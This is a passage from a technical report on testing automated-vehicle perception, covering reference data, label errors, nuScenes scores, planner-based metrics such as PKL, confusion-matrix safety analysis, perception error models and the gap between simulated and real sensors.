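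The three kinds of error follow from how the tester pairs objects in the two lists. Suppose the drone lists a car, a lorry, a cyclist and two pedestrians. The system lists the car 0.4 metres from its reference position, the lorry, one of the pedestrians, a "pedestrian" where the cyclist is, and a pedestrian on an empty piece of road. If the tester matches by position alone, the result is one missed pedestrian, one phantom, one classification error and a state error of 0.4 metres for the car. If the tester also requires matched objects to be of the same type, the cyclist counts as missed and the "pedestrian" in the cyclist's place as a second phantom, so the same list has two false negatives, two false positives and no classification errors.

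The drone also sees people whom the car cannot, and Hoss's advice on whether to count them depends on the purpose of the test. A test of the software should not penalise it for missing a pedestrian beyond the sensors' range, but a test of the whole system should reveal that limit. It is harder to decide whether to count a cyclist behind a lorry, because the system might still be tracking the cyclist from a moment ago or pick up radar echoes from underneath the lorry. If the planner always assumes that someone may be hidden there, the tester may not need to count the cyclist at all.

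### Subtracting the reference's share

Some of the measured difference between a system and its reference comes from the reference's own error. If the two errors are independent, the squares of their spreads add, as in the lander example, so the tester can subtract the reference's share. With a measured spread of 0.50 metres and a reference spread of 0.30 metres, the system's own spread is √(0.50² − 0.30²), or 0.40 metres.

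The result depends on how accurate the figure for the reference's spread is. If that spread were really 0.40 metres, the system's would be 0.30 metres. The formula also applies only to random variation, so it cannot remove a constant error such as the offset caused by a misplaced map.

It matters even more that the reference's errors are independent of the system's. Suppose the true spreads are 0.40 metres for the system and 0.30 for the reference, but their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because the same conditions mislead both. The measured spread of the differences between them then falls to 0.36 metres. A tester who subtracts the reference's 0.30 in quadrature, as before, will report a spread of 0.20 metres for the system, half the true figure.

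### References that share the car's blind spots

The cheapest reference comes from the test car itself. Developers save the raw sensor data and process them again later, with larger neural networks and no time limit. The offline software can also use later data to interpret earlier data. If a pedestrian disappears behind a van and comes out two seconds later, the software can fill in the path between. It can also track a cyclist back to when they were only a distant speck.

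Offline software that reprocesses a car's recordings cannot find a pedestrian the sensors never registered. If a dark coat reflected too little laser light and the low sun blinded the camera, both the live and the offline software will miss the person wearing it. Suppose 100 pedestrians cross and the live software misses 10 of them. The offline software finds seven of the 10, but the other three left no usable trace in the data. The reference then lists 97 pedestrians and the tester counts seven misses, a rate of 7.2% when the true rate is 10%. The two programs can share more misses if they learned from the same labelled examples, because both may then fail to recognise the same unusual wheelchair.

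Satellite positioning has a similar problem. Kurz, Mendes and colleagues (2022) point out that testers commonly check satellite receivers against reference tracks that rely on the same working principle and have the same errors. Tall buildings along a street can disturb both receivers at once. They instead photograph the vehicle from a helicopter, which gives positions accurate to about 10 centimetres without relying on the vehicle's satellite reception.

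A reference made from the same sensors as the recording is useful for testing whether new software gets as much as possible out of that recording, because it avoids blaming the software for the sensors' limits. It should not be used to show that the sensors are good enough.

### Choosing a reference

| Reference | Measures well | Cannot see | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera drone | All road users in a small area, including those hidden from the car | Anything under trees or bridges; most traffic in darkness | A crew, flight permission, and a new battery about every 20 minutes |
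| Satellite positioning with correction signals and motion sensors | Position and speed of equipped vehicles, to a few centimetres under open sky | Everyone without a receiver; unreliable near tall buildings and in tunnels | One set of equipment per participant |
| Human labelling of recordings | Type and outline of whatever a person can recognise in the data | Whatever the sensors did not record | Many hours of work for each hour of driving |
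| The car's own sensors, processed offline | Long recordings from many cars; objects that were briefly hidden | Whatever the sensors did not record | Computing time and checks on samples |
| Roadside sensors | All traffic at one place, for months | Everything outside that place; some hidden vehicles | Installation, calibration and maintenance |
| Motion-capture hall | Position and orientation of robots, to about a millimetre | Objects without markers; outdoor light, weather and distances | A room fitted with special cameras |

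Satellite positioning suits a test track where every participant works for the tester and can carry a receiver. However, a pedestrian carrying one in a backpack no longer looks like most pedestrians. The receiver also measures the position of its antenna rather than the centre of the car, so a mistake in the distance between the two shifts every reference position.

Motion capture tracks reflective markers with cameras around a room. It is an excellent check on a small robot's estimate of its own position, but it does not help much in testing whether a car will recognise a cyclist at 80 metres in rain.

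Roadside sensors must be checked against a reference before they can serve as a reference for a car's sensors. *Providentia* (2019) describes a roadside sensor system for assisting automated vehicles and evaluates it against 4K cameras on a helicopter. The usable reference data covered two minutes and contained 2,139 observations of vehicles. This is a lot of data about one traffic situation, but many of the observations are of the same vehicles moments apart, and two minutes is too short to cover a range of weather.

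### When the labels are wrong

The helicopter reference rarely contained false or badly misplaced vehicles, but it missed a few dark-coloured ones. If the roadside system detected one of these, the comparison would count the correct detection as a phantom. If the roadside cameras also missed it, the comparison would not count the miss as an error.

Such errors matter more as the system under test gets better. Suppose a recording contains 10,000 pedestrians and the labels omit 2% of them. The system misses 1% of the pedestrians, independently of the labels, and reports 50 who don't exist. It will detect 198 of the 200 unlabelled people, and each will count as a false positive. The tester will see 248 false positives, about four-fifths of which are real people. If developers train the next version to suppress these detections, they will teach it to ignore pedestrians.

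Having people review every disagreement between the system and the labels would correct nearly all of these errors at modest cost. It would not find the two pedestrians missing from both, because the two sources agree there. The number is as low as two in 10,000 only if the system and the labels miss people independently. If the labels come from software similar to the system under test, both may miss the same 80 people, and the review would find none of them. Reviewers therefore also need to check a random sample of scenes where the system and the labels agree, preferably with data from another sensor.

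Labellers need written rules to settle some disagreements, such as whether a car's wing mirrors belong inside its box or how to label a person mostly hidden behind a bus. Hoss recommends publishing these rules with a description of how people and software applied them, and measuring the labels' errors against a better reference. A drone's tracks need the same documentation and error measurement, because a neural network produces them and a smooth track can easily be mistaken for the truth.

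## The nuScenes score and the errors that matter for driving

Matching an object list to a reference gives a tester a list of missed cars, phantom pedestrians and misplaced boxes. To compare two perception systems, the tester has to turn each system's list into a score. Many research groups use the score that comes with nuScenes, the collection of recorded city drives on which a planner could do well without camera images. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) still follows its scoring rules.

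### Precision, recall and the area under a curve

Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) released *nuScenes*, a dataset of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. At half-second intervals, labellers drew a box around each object hit by at least one lidar or radar point, so objects that both sensors missed have no label. A detector has to find objects of ten types, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic cones, using at most half a second of sensor data.

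A reported box counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the centre of a labelled object of the same type. Precision is the share of reported objects that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found. With TP for correct detections, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Detectors give each box a confidence value, and the user chooses a cut-off below which boxes are ignored. Suppose a recording contains 10 pedestrians.

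| Confidence cut-off | Pedestrians reported | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 18 | 9 | 50% | 90% |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted for every possible cut-off. nuScenes leaves out the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10%, because the values there are noisy. It calculates AP for each of the ten types at each of four matching distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres). The mean of these 40 numbers is the mean average precision (mAP).

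AP combines results across all cut-offs, but a car has to use a single one. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) therefore also reports error counts at a fixed cut-off of 0.3. It treats recall as more important than precision for vulnerable road users, because missing a person is more dangerous than reporting one who isn't there.

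Caesar and colleagues match by distance because the usual overlap rule is too strict for small objects. If a detector's box is 60 centimetres wide and sits 60 centimetres to the side of the labelled box, the two don't overlap at all. The matching rule also affects which detector ranks highest. On bicycles, a camera-based detector beat both lidar-based ones under distance matching, while overlap matching gave every detector an AP of zero.

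### Five errors in one number

mAP shows whether a detector finds objects, but says little about how well it measures them. nuScenes therefore adds five average errors, calculated for boxes that match within 2 metres. They cover position, size, heading, velocity and attributes (for example, whether a person is sitting or standing). The size error is 1 minus the overlap of the two boxes after aligning their centres and headings, and the attribute error is the share of wrong attributes.

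The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines them:

NDS = [5 × mAP + sum of (1 − min(1, error))] / 10

The table shows two detectors that Caesar and colleagues compared.

| | PointPillars (lidar) | MonoDIS (camera) |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| Position error (metres) | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Size error | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Heading error (radians) | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Velocity error (metres per second) | 0.32 | 1.55 |
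| Attribute error | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| NDS | 45.3% | 38.4% |

For PointPillars, the mAP term is 5 × 0.305, or 1.525. The error terms are 0.48, 0.71, 0.50, 0.68 and 0.63, which add up to 3.00. The total of 4.525, divided by 10, gives 45.3%. MonoDIS gets 1.52 from its mAP and 2.32 from its error terms. Its velocity term is zero because its velocity error is above 1 metre per second.

MonoDIS would have received the same score with a velocity error of 10 metres per second. The cap stops one bad value from dominating the score, but it also means the score doesn't show how bad that value is. The formula counts errors of 1 metre, 1 radian (57 degrees) and 1 metre per second equally, which makes them easy to add up but has no particular connection to the risk of a crash.

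Although PointPillars had the clearly higher overall score, it was also close to useless for finding bicycles, with an AP of 1.1% compared with 24.5% for MonoDIS.

### Two detectors with the same score

Two hypothetical detectors make no errors except missing some objects. Detector A misses one car in ten, always a parked car 45 metres away in a side street. Detector B misses one pedestrian in ten, always someone in the lane 15 metres ahead.

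Each detector has an AP of 88.9% for the type it sometimes misses. This is slightly below 90% because nuScenes ignores the lowest tenth of the recall range. With 100% for the other nine types, both detectors have an mAP of 98.9% and an NDS of 99.4%. Detector A's misses would rarely affect the drive, but detector B's could cause the car to kill someone.

The ten types have equal weight, so a missed object of a rare type lowers the score more than a missed car does. Within the scoring range, an object's distance and direction do not affect the score. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* says that NDS directly supports safety because it measures how well a system detects objects. That is reasonable for large differences in detection quality, but a buyer cannot use a 99.4% score to tell detector A from detector B.

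### Measuring the change in the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, measure how much a detector's errors would change the car's plan. They run the same planner on the labelled objects and on the detected objects, then compare the results. The planner assigns a probability to each place the car might be at each moment in the next few seconds, rather than choosing a single path.

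Their metric is called planning KL-divergence (PKL). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = sum over all positions x of P(x) × ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

PKL = sum over all future time steps of D(P ‖ Q)

Here P is the planner's distribution when it is given the labelled objects, and Q is its distribution when it is given the detected ones. If the detections are perfect, P and Q are identical and PKL is zero. PKL is also zero if the detection errors don't affect the plan.

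A simplified example has one time step and three possible outcomes. A pedestrian is in the lane ahead, and a car is parked in a distant side street.

| Objects given to the planner | Stop | Slow down | Drive on | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled objects | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Parked car missing (detector A) | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.0004 |
| Pedestrian missing (detector B) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 2.9 |

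Nearly all of detector B's result comes from the first outcome, which contributes 0.80 × ln(0.80 / 0.02) = 2.95. Without the pedestrian in its input, the planner almost certainly wouldn't have stopped, even though it almost certainly should have.

The real planner is a neural network. Its input is a map of crossings, walkways and car parks, and the boxes from the last two seconds. It divides the area around the car into 30-centimetre squares and predicts the car's position at quarter-second intervals over about four seconds. Philion and colleagues trained it on about 1.2 million recorded car paths in nuScenes, so it imitates human drivers. The position it predicted as most likely was on average 1.27 metres from where the recording car actually went.

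To keep the calculation manageable, they assume that the car gets no new sensor data during those few seconds and that nobody reacts to anybody else. PKL is therefore still an open-loop metric, although it includes a planner.

In one experiment, Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene and varied how far the deleted vehicles were from the car. NDS stayed roughly the same, but PKL became worse when the missing vehicles were close to the car or moving fast. The planner had learned these priorities from the recorded drives.

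They also looked for the moment when MEGVII, the detector that won the 2019 nuScenes challenge, scored worst on PKL. It had reported a phantom vehicle directly in front of the car, which made the truck ahead appear to be reversing, and the planner predicted that the car would stop instead of driving on. In its best-scoring moment, MEGVII reported several phantom pedestrians, but they made no difference because the car was waiting at a traffic light. Philion and colleagues don't recommend using PKL alone, because a robotaxi might still need to detect people on the pavement correctly.

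A separate analysis, *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), found that PKL and mAP broadly agreed on which detectors were better, but differed in conditions such as dense traffic, rain and darkness. When the recording car was standing still, MEGVII's mAP was 0.49 and its PKL was 0.13. In the slowest group of moving scenes, its mAP was similar, at 0.51, but its PKL was about ten times as high, at 1.35. The difference in PKL is plausible because detection errors have little effect on the plan of a car that will stay where it is.

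### Asking people which errors are worse

Philion and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare two sets of detection errors in the same scene and choose the more dangerous one. They collected 730 responses on 75 scenes. In 79% of responses, the worker chose the set that scored worse on PKL rather than the set that scored worse on NDS.

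The researchers chose scenes where the two metrics disagreed, so the 79% doesn't show how often PKL or NDS is right in general. They also had to use an adapted version of NDS for these two-second clips, because NDS is designed to score a whole dataset.

Some workers misunderstood the task. Comments such as "Herbie runs into an object" (Herbie was the car's name in the survey) suggest that they mistook a phantom object for a real collision. More importantly, most online workers can be wrong about what causes crashes. The survey is fair evidence that PKL fits common sense better than NDS does, but it doesn't show that a car with a better PKL drives more safely.

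### From an error table to the probability of stopping

A different approach starts with a safety requirement and calculates how often the car will meet it. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) uses the example of a pedestrian waiting beside the road. The car's perception software assigns one of three labels at each time step. A table called a confusion matrix gives the probability of each label for each true situation.

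| Label | True situation: pedestrian | True situation: other object | True situation: nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing there | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The road is a row of 65 numbered cells, and a pedestrian may be waiting next to cell 57. The car must stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian, and must not stop in that cell if there isn't. In either case, it must not stop earlier. The researchers write these rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen, so that a computer can check them.

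The controller treats the latest label as correct. If the label is "pedestrian", it slows the car to a stop in cell 56. If the label is "other object", it slows the car to one cell per step and keeps going. If the label is "nothing there", it speeds the car up to the maximum. The speed can change by only one cell per step at a time.

The researchers combine the table and the controller into a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each state consists of the car's position and speed. To find the probability of moving from one state to another, they add the probabilities of all the labels that would lead the controller to cause that move. A program called Storm then calculates the probability that the car meets the requirement.

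One case can be worked out by hand. The car starts in cell 1 at its maximum speed of 10 cells per step. To stop in cell 56, it has to slow down at every step, because 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55. In each of the first nine steps, either "pedestrian" or "other object" makes the controller slow down, and together they have a probability of 12/15. In the tenth step, only "pedestrian" stops the car, with a probability of 10/15. The probability of stopping correctly is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or 0.0895. The paper prints 0.895, with the decimal point in the wrong place.

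So a car whose detector recognises the pedestrian two-thirds of the time stops correctly in only 9% of runs. If all ten labels had the same chance of being good enough, that chance would need to be 99.9% for the car to stop correctly in 99% of runs. A car that starts at a lower speed stops correctly more often, because it has time to recover from a wrong label.

Raising recall for pedestrians makes the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian. It also usually lowers precision, which makes the car more likely to stop when nobody is there and so break another of the rules. The best compromise depends on how serious each failure is, which neither precision nor recall measures.

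### Which pedestrians the planner needs

The numbers in the 2021 error table were invented. Badithela's doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, *Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems* (2024), applies the method to a version of PointPillars and the nuScenes validation scenes. Of 23,500 labelled pedestrians, the software correctly detected 14,884 (63%), labelled 650 as other objects and missed 7,966. The correct detection rate was about the same within 10 metres of the car (64%) as between 31 and 40 metres (60%).

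Counting each pedestrian separately can be too strict. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, give the example of a group waiting at a crossing. If the car stops for one of them, it makes no difference whether the software has found the others. Badithela et al. therefore build the table from statements the planner uses, such as "there is a pedestrian at this distance".

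Checking the statement for a whole ring around the car can be too generous, because detecting a pedestrian behind the car might be enough to make it true. The thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* therefore divides each ring into patches about as wide as a car (2.5 metres) and checks the statement for each patch. Within 10 metres, the software reported a pedestrian in 65% of the patches that contained only pedestrians, compared with 72% for whole rings. The same software can therefore have different error rates depending on what the planner has to know.

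### Working back from a safety target

The chapter also runs the calculation in reverse to find how good a detector would have to be. In one example, the car must behave correctly towards a pedestrian with a probability of at least 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crossing, from 1 to 10 units. Simulations of the controller showed that if the detector recognises pedestrians at a rate r of at least 0.6, the car behaves correctly with a probability of at least 1.58r − 0.622.

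Combining the two formulas gives r ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d, so at a distance of 1 unit the detector must recognise about 96% of pedestrians. PointPillars achieved 63%, which would guarantee correct behaviour in only 38% of cases.

The target in this example is very weak. At 5 units it allows the car to behave incorrectly half the time, and at 10 units it requires nothing. The chapter acknowledges that its probabilities fall far short of the safety levels expected of such systems, which often allow only one failure in a million to one in a billion. It also assumes that the scene is static and that the software places every object correctly. But unlike NDS, the method gives an engineering team a minimum detection rate and a reason for it.

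### Misses that come in a row

Badithela's model treats each label as an independent draw from the table. But real errors tend to last, because whatever caused a miss in one frame, such as a dark coat or low sun, is usually still there in the next.

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the car will hit her if the detector misses her five frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing her in any given five consecutive frames is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If instead 80% of misses are followed by another miss, the first miss still has a probability of 0.1, but each of the next four has a probability of 0.8. The probability of five misses in a row is then 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.041, which is about 4,100 times as high.

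A detector can have an overall miss rate of 10% whether or not its errors persist across frames. With persistent errors, the rate is still 10% if a miss follows a successful detection only 2.2% of the time. Recall is identical, and NDS may not distinguish the two detectors. At 10 frames per second, a five-frame miss lasts half a second, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 7 metres.

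Tracking software can bridge short gaps by keeping an object in the world model for a few frames after the last detection. If it can bridge four missed frames, it will lose the pedestrian in only one gap in 10,000 when misses are independent, but in 41% of gaps when they persist as in the example. Tracking would probably improve the results in the thesis chapter, as predicted there, but the size of the improvement depends on how persistent the misses are, which the error table doesn't show.

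Persistence can also improve the outcome. In the 2021 example, the car had to get a suitable label ten times in a row to stop correctly. If the first label stayed the same throughout the approach, the car would stop correctly in 67% of runs instead of 9%. Assuming that detections are independent is therefore too pessimistic when a single bad detection causes failure, as it does here, but too optimistic when a single good detection is enough to prevent it.

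nuScenes has a measure of persistence, but it belongs to a separate tracking test and isn't part of NDS. The longest gap duration is the longest time for which a tracker loses an object. Caesar and colleagues introduced it because many brief interruptions may be more acceptable than missing an object for several seconds. Of the three detectors they used for tracking, MonoDIS gave the shortest gaps, although it had the most interruptions and was far behind the best detector on NDS. Since nuScenes labels only two moments per second, though, a gap of 0.4 seconds can fall between them and go unnoticed.

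### When the planner is wrong

A metric that uses a planner inherits the planner's faults. If the planner hardly reacts to cyclists, a detector can miss every cyclist and still get a good PKL. Philion and colleagues claim only that their planner is good enough to produce sensible rankings. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* points out that the planner isn't given the car's route, so at a junction it may lack the information to choose between turning left and right.

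*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) proposes a metric, TIP, based on how much perception errors change the planner's costs, and reports serious errors that PKL misses. In one case, wrong detections made the car brake so abruptly that its deceleration changed at 76.4 metres per second cubed, compared with 0.72 when the planner had the true objects. PKL had a magnitude of about 0.8 for this case, and TIP had a value of 115. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and the example may favour TIP because it comes from the paper proposing that metric, but it shows that the choice of planner-based metric matters.

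PKL can also miss the same perception errors as an output test. In the earlier example of 100 stops, the car missed the dummy pedestrian in 12 runs but braked for a van just beyond the crossing. A planner would produce nearly the same plan with or without the pedestrian in the list, so PKL would be close to zero in those runs, while a count of missed pedestrians would include all 12.

The planner also changes over time. If a company releases a more cautious planner, every detector's score changes even though the detectors haven't. Researchers can avoid this by agreeing on one fixed planner, but then the scores depend on a planner that no car uses.

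How serious this is depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants to know whether its next car is safe should use the planner that will be in the car, and repeat the test when the planner changes. The dependence on the planner is useful there, because a detection error that one planner tolerates may be fatal with another. It is a drawback for a public ranking of detectors from different groups. Running several different planners would show which results depend on the choice of planner.

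A metric can also weight errors without a planner. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) assigns each object a criticality and calculates a Critical Average Precision from it. This would separate detector A from detector B, and its rules can be inspected. But people write those rules and may overlook a danger, just as a planner may. Reporting plain error counts alongside any weighted score takes little effort and guards against both kinds of oversight.

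### Whether offline scores predict driving

All these scores come from recordings, so their value depends on whether a car with a better score drives better. The studies from 2025 and 2026 described at the start of the report found that distance from a human driver's path predicts closed-loop driving poorly. In one of them, a composite score with safety checks predicted it much better.

Those studies scored the paths that planners chose, so they don't show whether NDS or PKL is the better guide to perception. They do support the general idea behind PKL, that dangerous errors should get more weight.

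Newer perception metrics follow the same idea. *EPSM* (2025) combines object detection and lane detection in one offline safety score that accounts for how severe a resulting accident would be. Its developers state that it cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

A direct test would be to connect a range of detectors to the same planner, run each combination in a driving simulator, and check which offline score best predicts collisions. This would need a good number of detectors, because with only eight, a correlation has to be above about 0.71 to be distinguished from chance at the usual 5% level. The test would also have to be repeated with other planners, for the reasons above.

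### What the safety standards require

None of the main safety standards sets a minimum NDS, recall or any other general pass mark for perception.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car is broken, for example when low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera. Its preliminary version, ISO/PAS 21448, which Hoss and colleagues reviewed, required developers to identify conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour and to assess their effects. It listed aspects to consider when testing perception but did not specify the tests. It covered driver assistance and, by its own account, was probably not sufficient for higher levels of automation. Under the full standard of 2022, developers are to set acceptance criteria themselves.

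ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It addresses how developers derive safety requirements for components that use machine learning and how they argue that the components meet them, but it does not prescribe a detection rate. UL 4600 comes closest to naming a metric, since it requires rates of false negatives and false positives, but it sets no maximum for either.

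The UN regulation on automated lane keeping is more specific about sensing. According to Hoss and colleagues, it requires a minimum field of view and requires the car to detect when conditions reduce its sensing range. The organisation that approves the car tests this with small targets, such as pedestrians and motorcycles, near the edge of that field. The regulation sets where the sensors must work, on one type of road, but sets no limit on how often they may fail there.

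A general limit on missed pedestrians would be hard to write. In Badithela's example, the same error table gives very different results depending on the starting speed, and how long errors persist can change the result by a factor of thousands. A regulator could instead require each manufacturer to state the error rates its planner can tolerate, including how long a miss may last, and to show that the perception system stays within those limits.

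## Simulating perception errors instead of sensors

A manufacturer that has to state which perception errors its planner can tolerate needs a way to produce those errors on demand. A driving simulator stores the exact position of every object, so a program can add realistic errors to this true object list and pass the result to the planner. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues call such a program a perception error model in *PEM* (2023).

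The planner receives W + E, where W is the true object list and E is the error that the sensors and perception software add. The error model takes W from the simulator and generates a realistic E. It replaces both the sensors and the perception software, so the simulator doesn't have to produce images or lidar points.

### Turning recorded errors into a model

To measure real errors, the team replayed the nuScenes recordings through the perception module of Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, and compared the resulting object lists with the nuScenes labels. They did this with the front camera alone, the lidar alone, and camera, lidar and radar together, which gave them three error models.

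Each model divides the area around the car into cells 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide. For each cell it distinguishes four levels of visibility, from mostly hidden objects to objects at least 80% visible. Seven numbers describe the errors for each combination of cell and visibility level. Two are detection probabilities, one for objects the software detected in the previous step and one for objects it missed. The other five describe a bell curve for the position error: the mean and spread of the distance error, the mean and spread of the direction error, and the correlation between the two errors.

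Suppose a fully visible pedestrian is 35 metres ahead, in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane. In her cell, the software has a 95% chance of detecting her if it detected her in the previous step and a 30% chance if it didn't. Over time it detects her in 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or 86%, of steps, but after losing her it takes 3.3 steps on average to detect her again. If the model detects her, it then draws a position error. A direction error of 3 degrees would shift her reported position 1.8 metres sideways, just outside the lane.

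nuScenes has labels every half-second, so 3.3 steps last 1.7 seconds. A simulator that used the same probabilities ten times per second would shorten the average gap to a third of a second, and the planner would have a much easier task.

If the grid reaches out to 100 metres, there are 480 combinations of cell and visibility, and many will contain few recorded objects. The team therefore assumed that neighbouring cells have similar errors, and gave any cell without data the average of its neighbours. This is a reasonable way to fill gaps, but the error estimates for a mostly hidden pedestrian 70 metres away may come largely from other cells.

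Piazzoni and colleagues also matched a detection to a label up to 10 metres away, so a false detection 8 metres from a missed pedestrian counts as detecting that pedestrian in the wrong position. The combinations do not include the object's type, so the model gives a pedestrian and a lorry in the same cell the same error rates. Because nuScenes leaves out objects that no lidar or radar point hit, the model cannot learn how often the sensors miss such objects.

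### Three scenarios, 500 runs each

The team connected each error model to Apollo's planner in SVL, an open-source driving simulator. In the first scenario, a pedestrian steps in front of the car on a straight road. In the second, the car comes up behind a vehicle travelling at 7 metres per second (25 kilometres per hour). The third combines both, and the slower vehicle may hide the pedestrian.

The researchers considered coming within 1 metre of the obstacle as serious as a collision. The table shows how often this happened in 500 runs, using figures from an earlier version of the paper, *PEM* (2023).

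| Sensors in the error model | Pedestrian | Slower vehicle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first scenario, Piazzoni and colleagues found that the camera's model placed the pedestrian so inaccurately that the planner did not recognise the coming collision. The model detected her about as often as the other two did, so the three sensor sets would have looked roughly equal if judged by recall.

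The camera did better when the slower vehicle was also present, which the researchers attribute to more cautious driving with two obstacles ahead. A tester who looked only at the combined scenario would have underestimated how dangerous the position errors were.

Part of the camera's failure may come from the error model, which, unlike the one Krajewski's team built, draws a new position error at every step. A planner may then be unable to tell where the pedestrian is going. The wide matching distance may also have inflated the errors. The results also describe only one version of Apollo's software, applied to the cameras of a different car, so they don't show that a car with only a camera is unsafe.

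A scenario with no close approaches in 500 runs could still have a true close-approach rate as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

### What an error model leaves out

An error model can only produce the kinds of error its builders included. This one never invents objects, so a planner that brakes hard at every detection would do well in it, even though phantom objects would make that planner dangerous in traffic. Uber had added its one-second delay before braking because of such false alarms. The model also never changes an object's type, so it could not have reproduced the changing labels in Tempe.

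Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error model valid only if the car behaves as it would with its real sensors and perception software. Checking this for a model built from real recordings would require physical tests. A simpler check, which they consider less effective, is to compare the size and distribution of the modelled errors with those of the real errors.

For a planner team, being able to change the errors is probably more useful than having an exact copy of today's perception system. The researchers' earlier work, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), used hand-designed error models. To find out what the planner tolerates, a team can use such a model to raise the miss rate or lengthen the gaps until the car starts to crash. *CoPEM* (2022) extends the method to vehicles that share what they perceive.

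### Giving the real software simulated signals

The alternative is to simulate the sensors. The simulator generates camera images, lidar points or radar echoes, and the car's own perception software processes them.

| | Perception error model | Synthetic sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Software under test | Planner | Perception and planner |
| Perception errors | Only kinds that the builders included | Can include unknown kinds, if the simulation contains their causes |
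| Main requirement | Labelled recordings from the real system | Detailed models of sensors and scenery, and much more computing time |

The condition in the second row is demanding. Suppose a lidar can detect a surface that reflects 10% of its light from up to 100 metres away. The echo weakens with the square of the distance, so in clear air the same lidar can detect a coat that reflects only 2.5% from up to 50 metres away. If the simulator gives all clothing a reflectivity of 10%, it will produce lidar points for a pedestrian in that coat at 80 metres, where the real sensor would detect nothing. The perception software will find her in simulation, so running more simulations will not reveal the problem.

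The review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that simulators often ignore delays, the drift of motion sensors and satellite signals that bounce off buildings. Generic materials and simplified shapes also remove details that perception software may rely on. *LiDARsim* (2020) criticises earlier lidar simulators for ignoring surface reflectivity and the angle at which the laser hits.

A simulator can also cause errors that would never happen on a road, because a neural network may react to oddities in the artificial images. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that synthetic data can produce false positives without anyone modeling them, but testers still need to know how often and why real false positives occur to judge whether the simulated ones are realistic. So simulating sensors and simulating perception errors both depend on measurements of the real system's errors.

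### Recreating a recorded drive

Engineers can begin by checking a sensor model on its own. Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues compared three real cameras with their simulated versions in *Methodology, Procedures and Protocols for Evaluation of Applications and Virtual Test Facilities*, a report from a French research project. They measured lens distortion and darkening towards the corners in images of the same calibration charts. This checks the camera model but not the simulated street in front of it.

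Testers check both together by recreating a real drive. Ngo, Bauer and Resch (2021) did this for radar in *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception*. They recorded drives on a proving ground, where satellite positioning and motion sensors measured the movements of every vehicle. They then reproduced those movements in a simulator and ran the same tracking software on the real and the simulated radar data.

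They compared the two versions' raw data by how many points the radar produced and how closely the simulated points matched the real ones in position and speed. They compared the tracking results by the number of vehicles and their positions and outlines.

The researchers tested three radar models: an ideal model that detects every vehicle within range without measurement errors, a model learned from real radar measurements, and a model that traces the paths of radio waves. In one test, a vehicle drove a figure of eight in front of a stationary radar. The ideal model produced the most realistic vehicle outlines, which overlapped with those from the real data by 0.55, compared with 0.35 for each of the others. But its raw data were the least realistic, and it had the largest overall gap between simulated and real data. A team that looked only at the outlines might have chosen the model that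 simulates no measurement errors.

The model that traces radio waves had the smallest gap in almost all eight kinds of scenario, but did relatively poorly when several vehicles crossed in front of the radar. A successful validation therefore applies to the kinds of scene the testers compared, and is weak evidence about others.

### The same race, real and simulated

*Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues, 2023) measured the gap between simulated and real lidar data. It cites an earlier detector that scored up to 87% on simulated data but at best 19% on real recordings. The earlier study used different scenes for the simulated and real data, so it could not show how much of the drop came from the simulated sensor.

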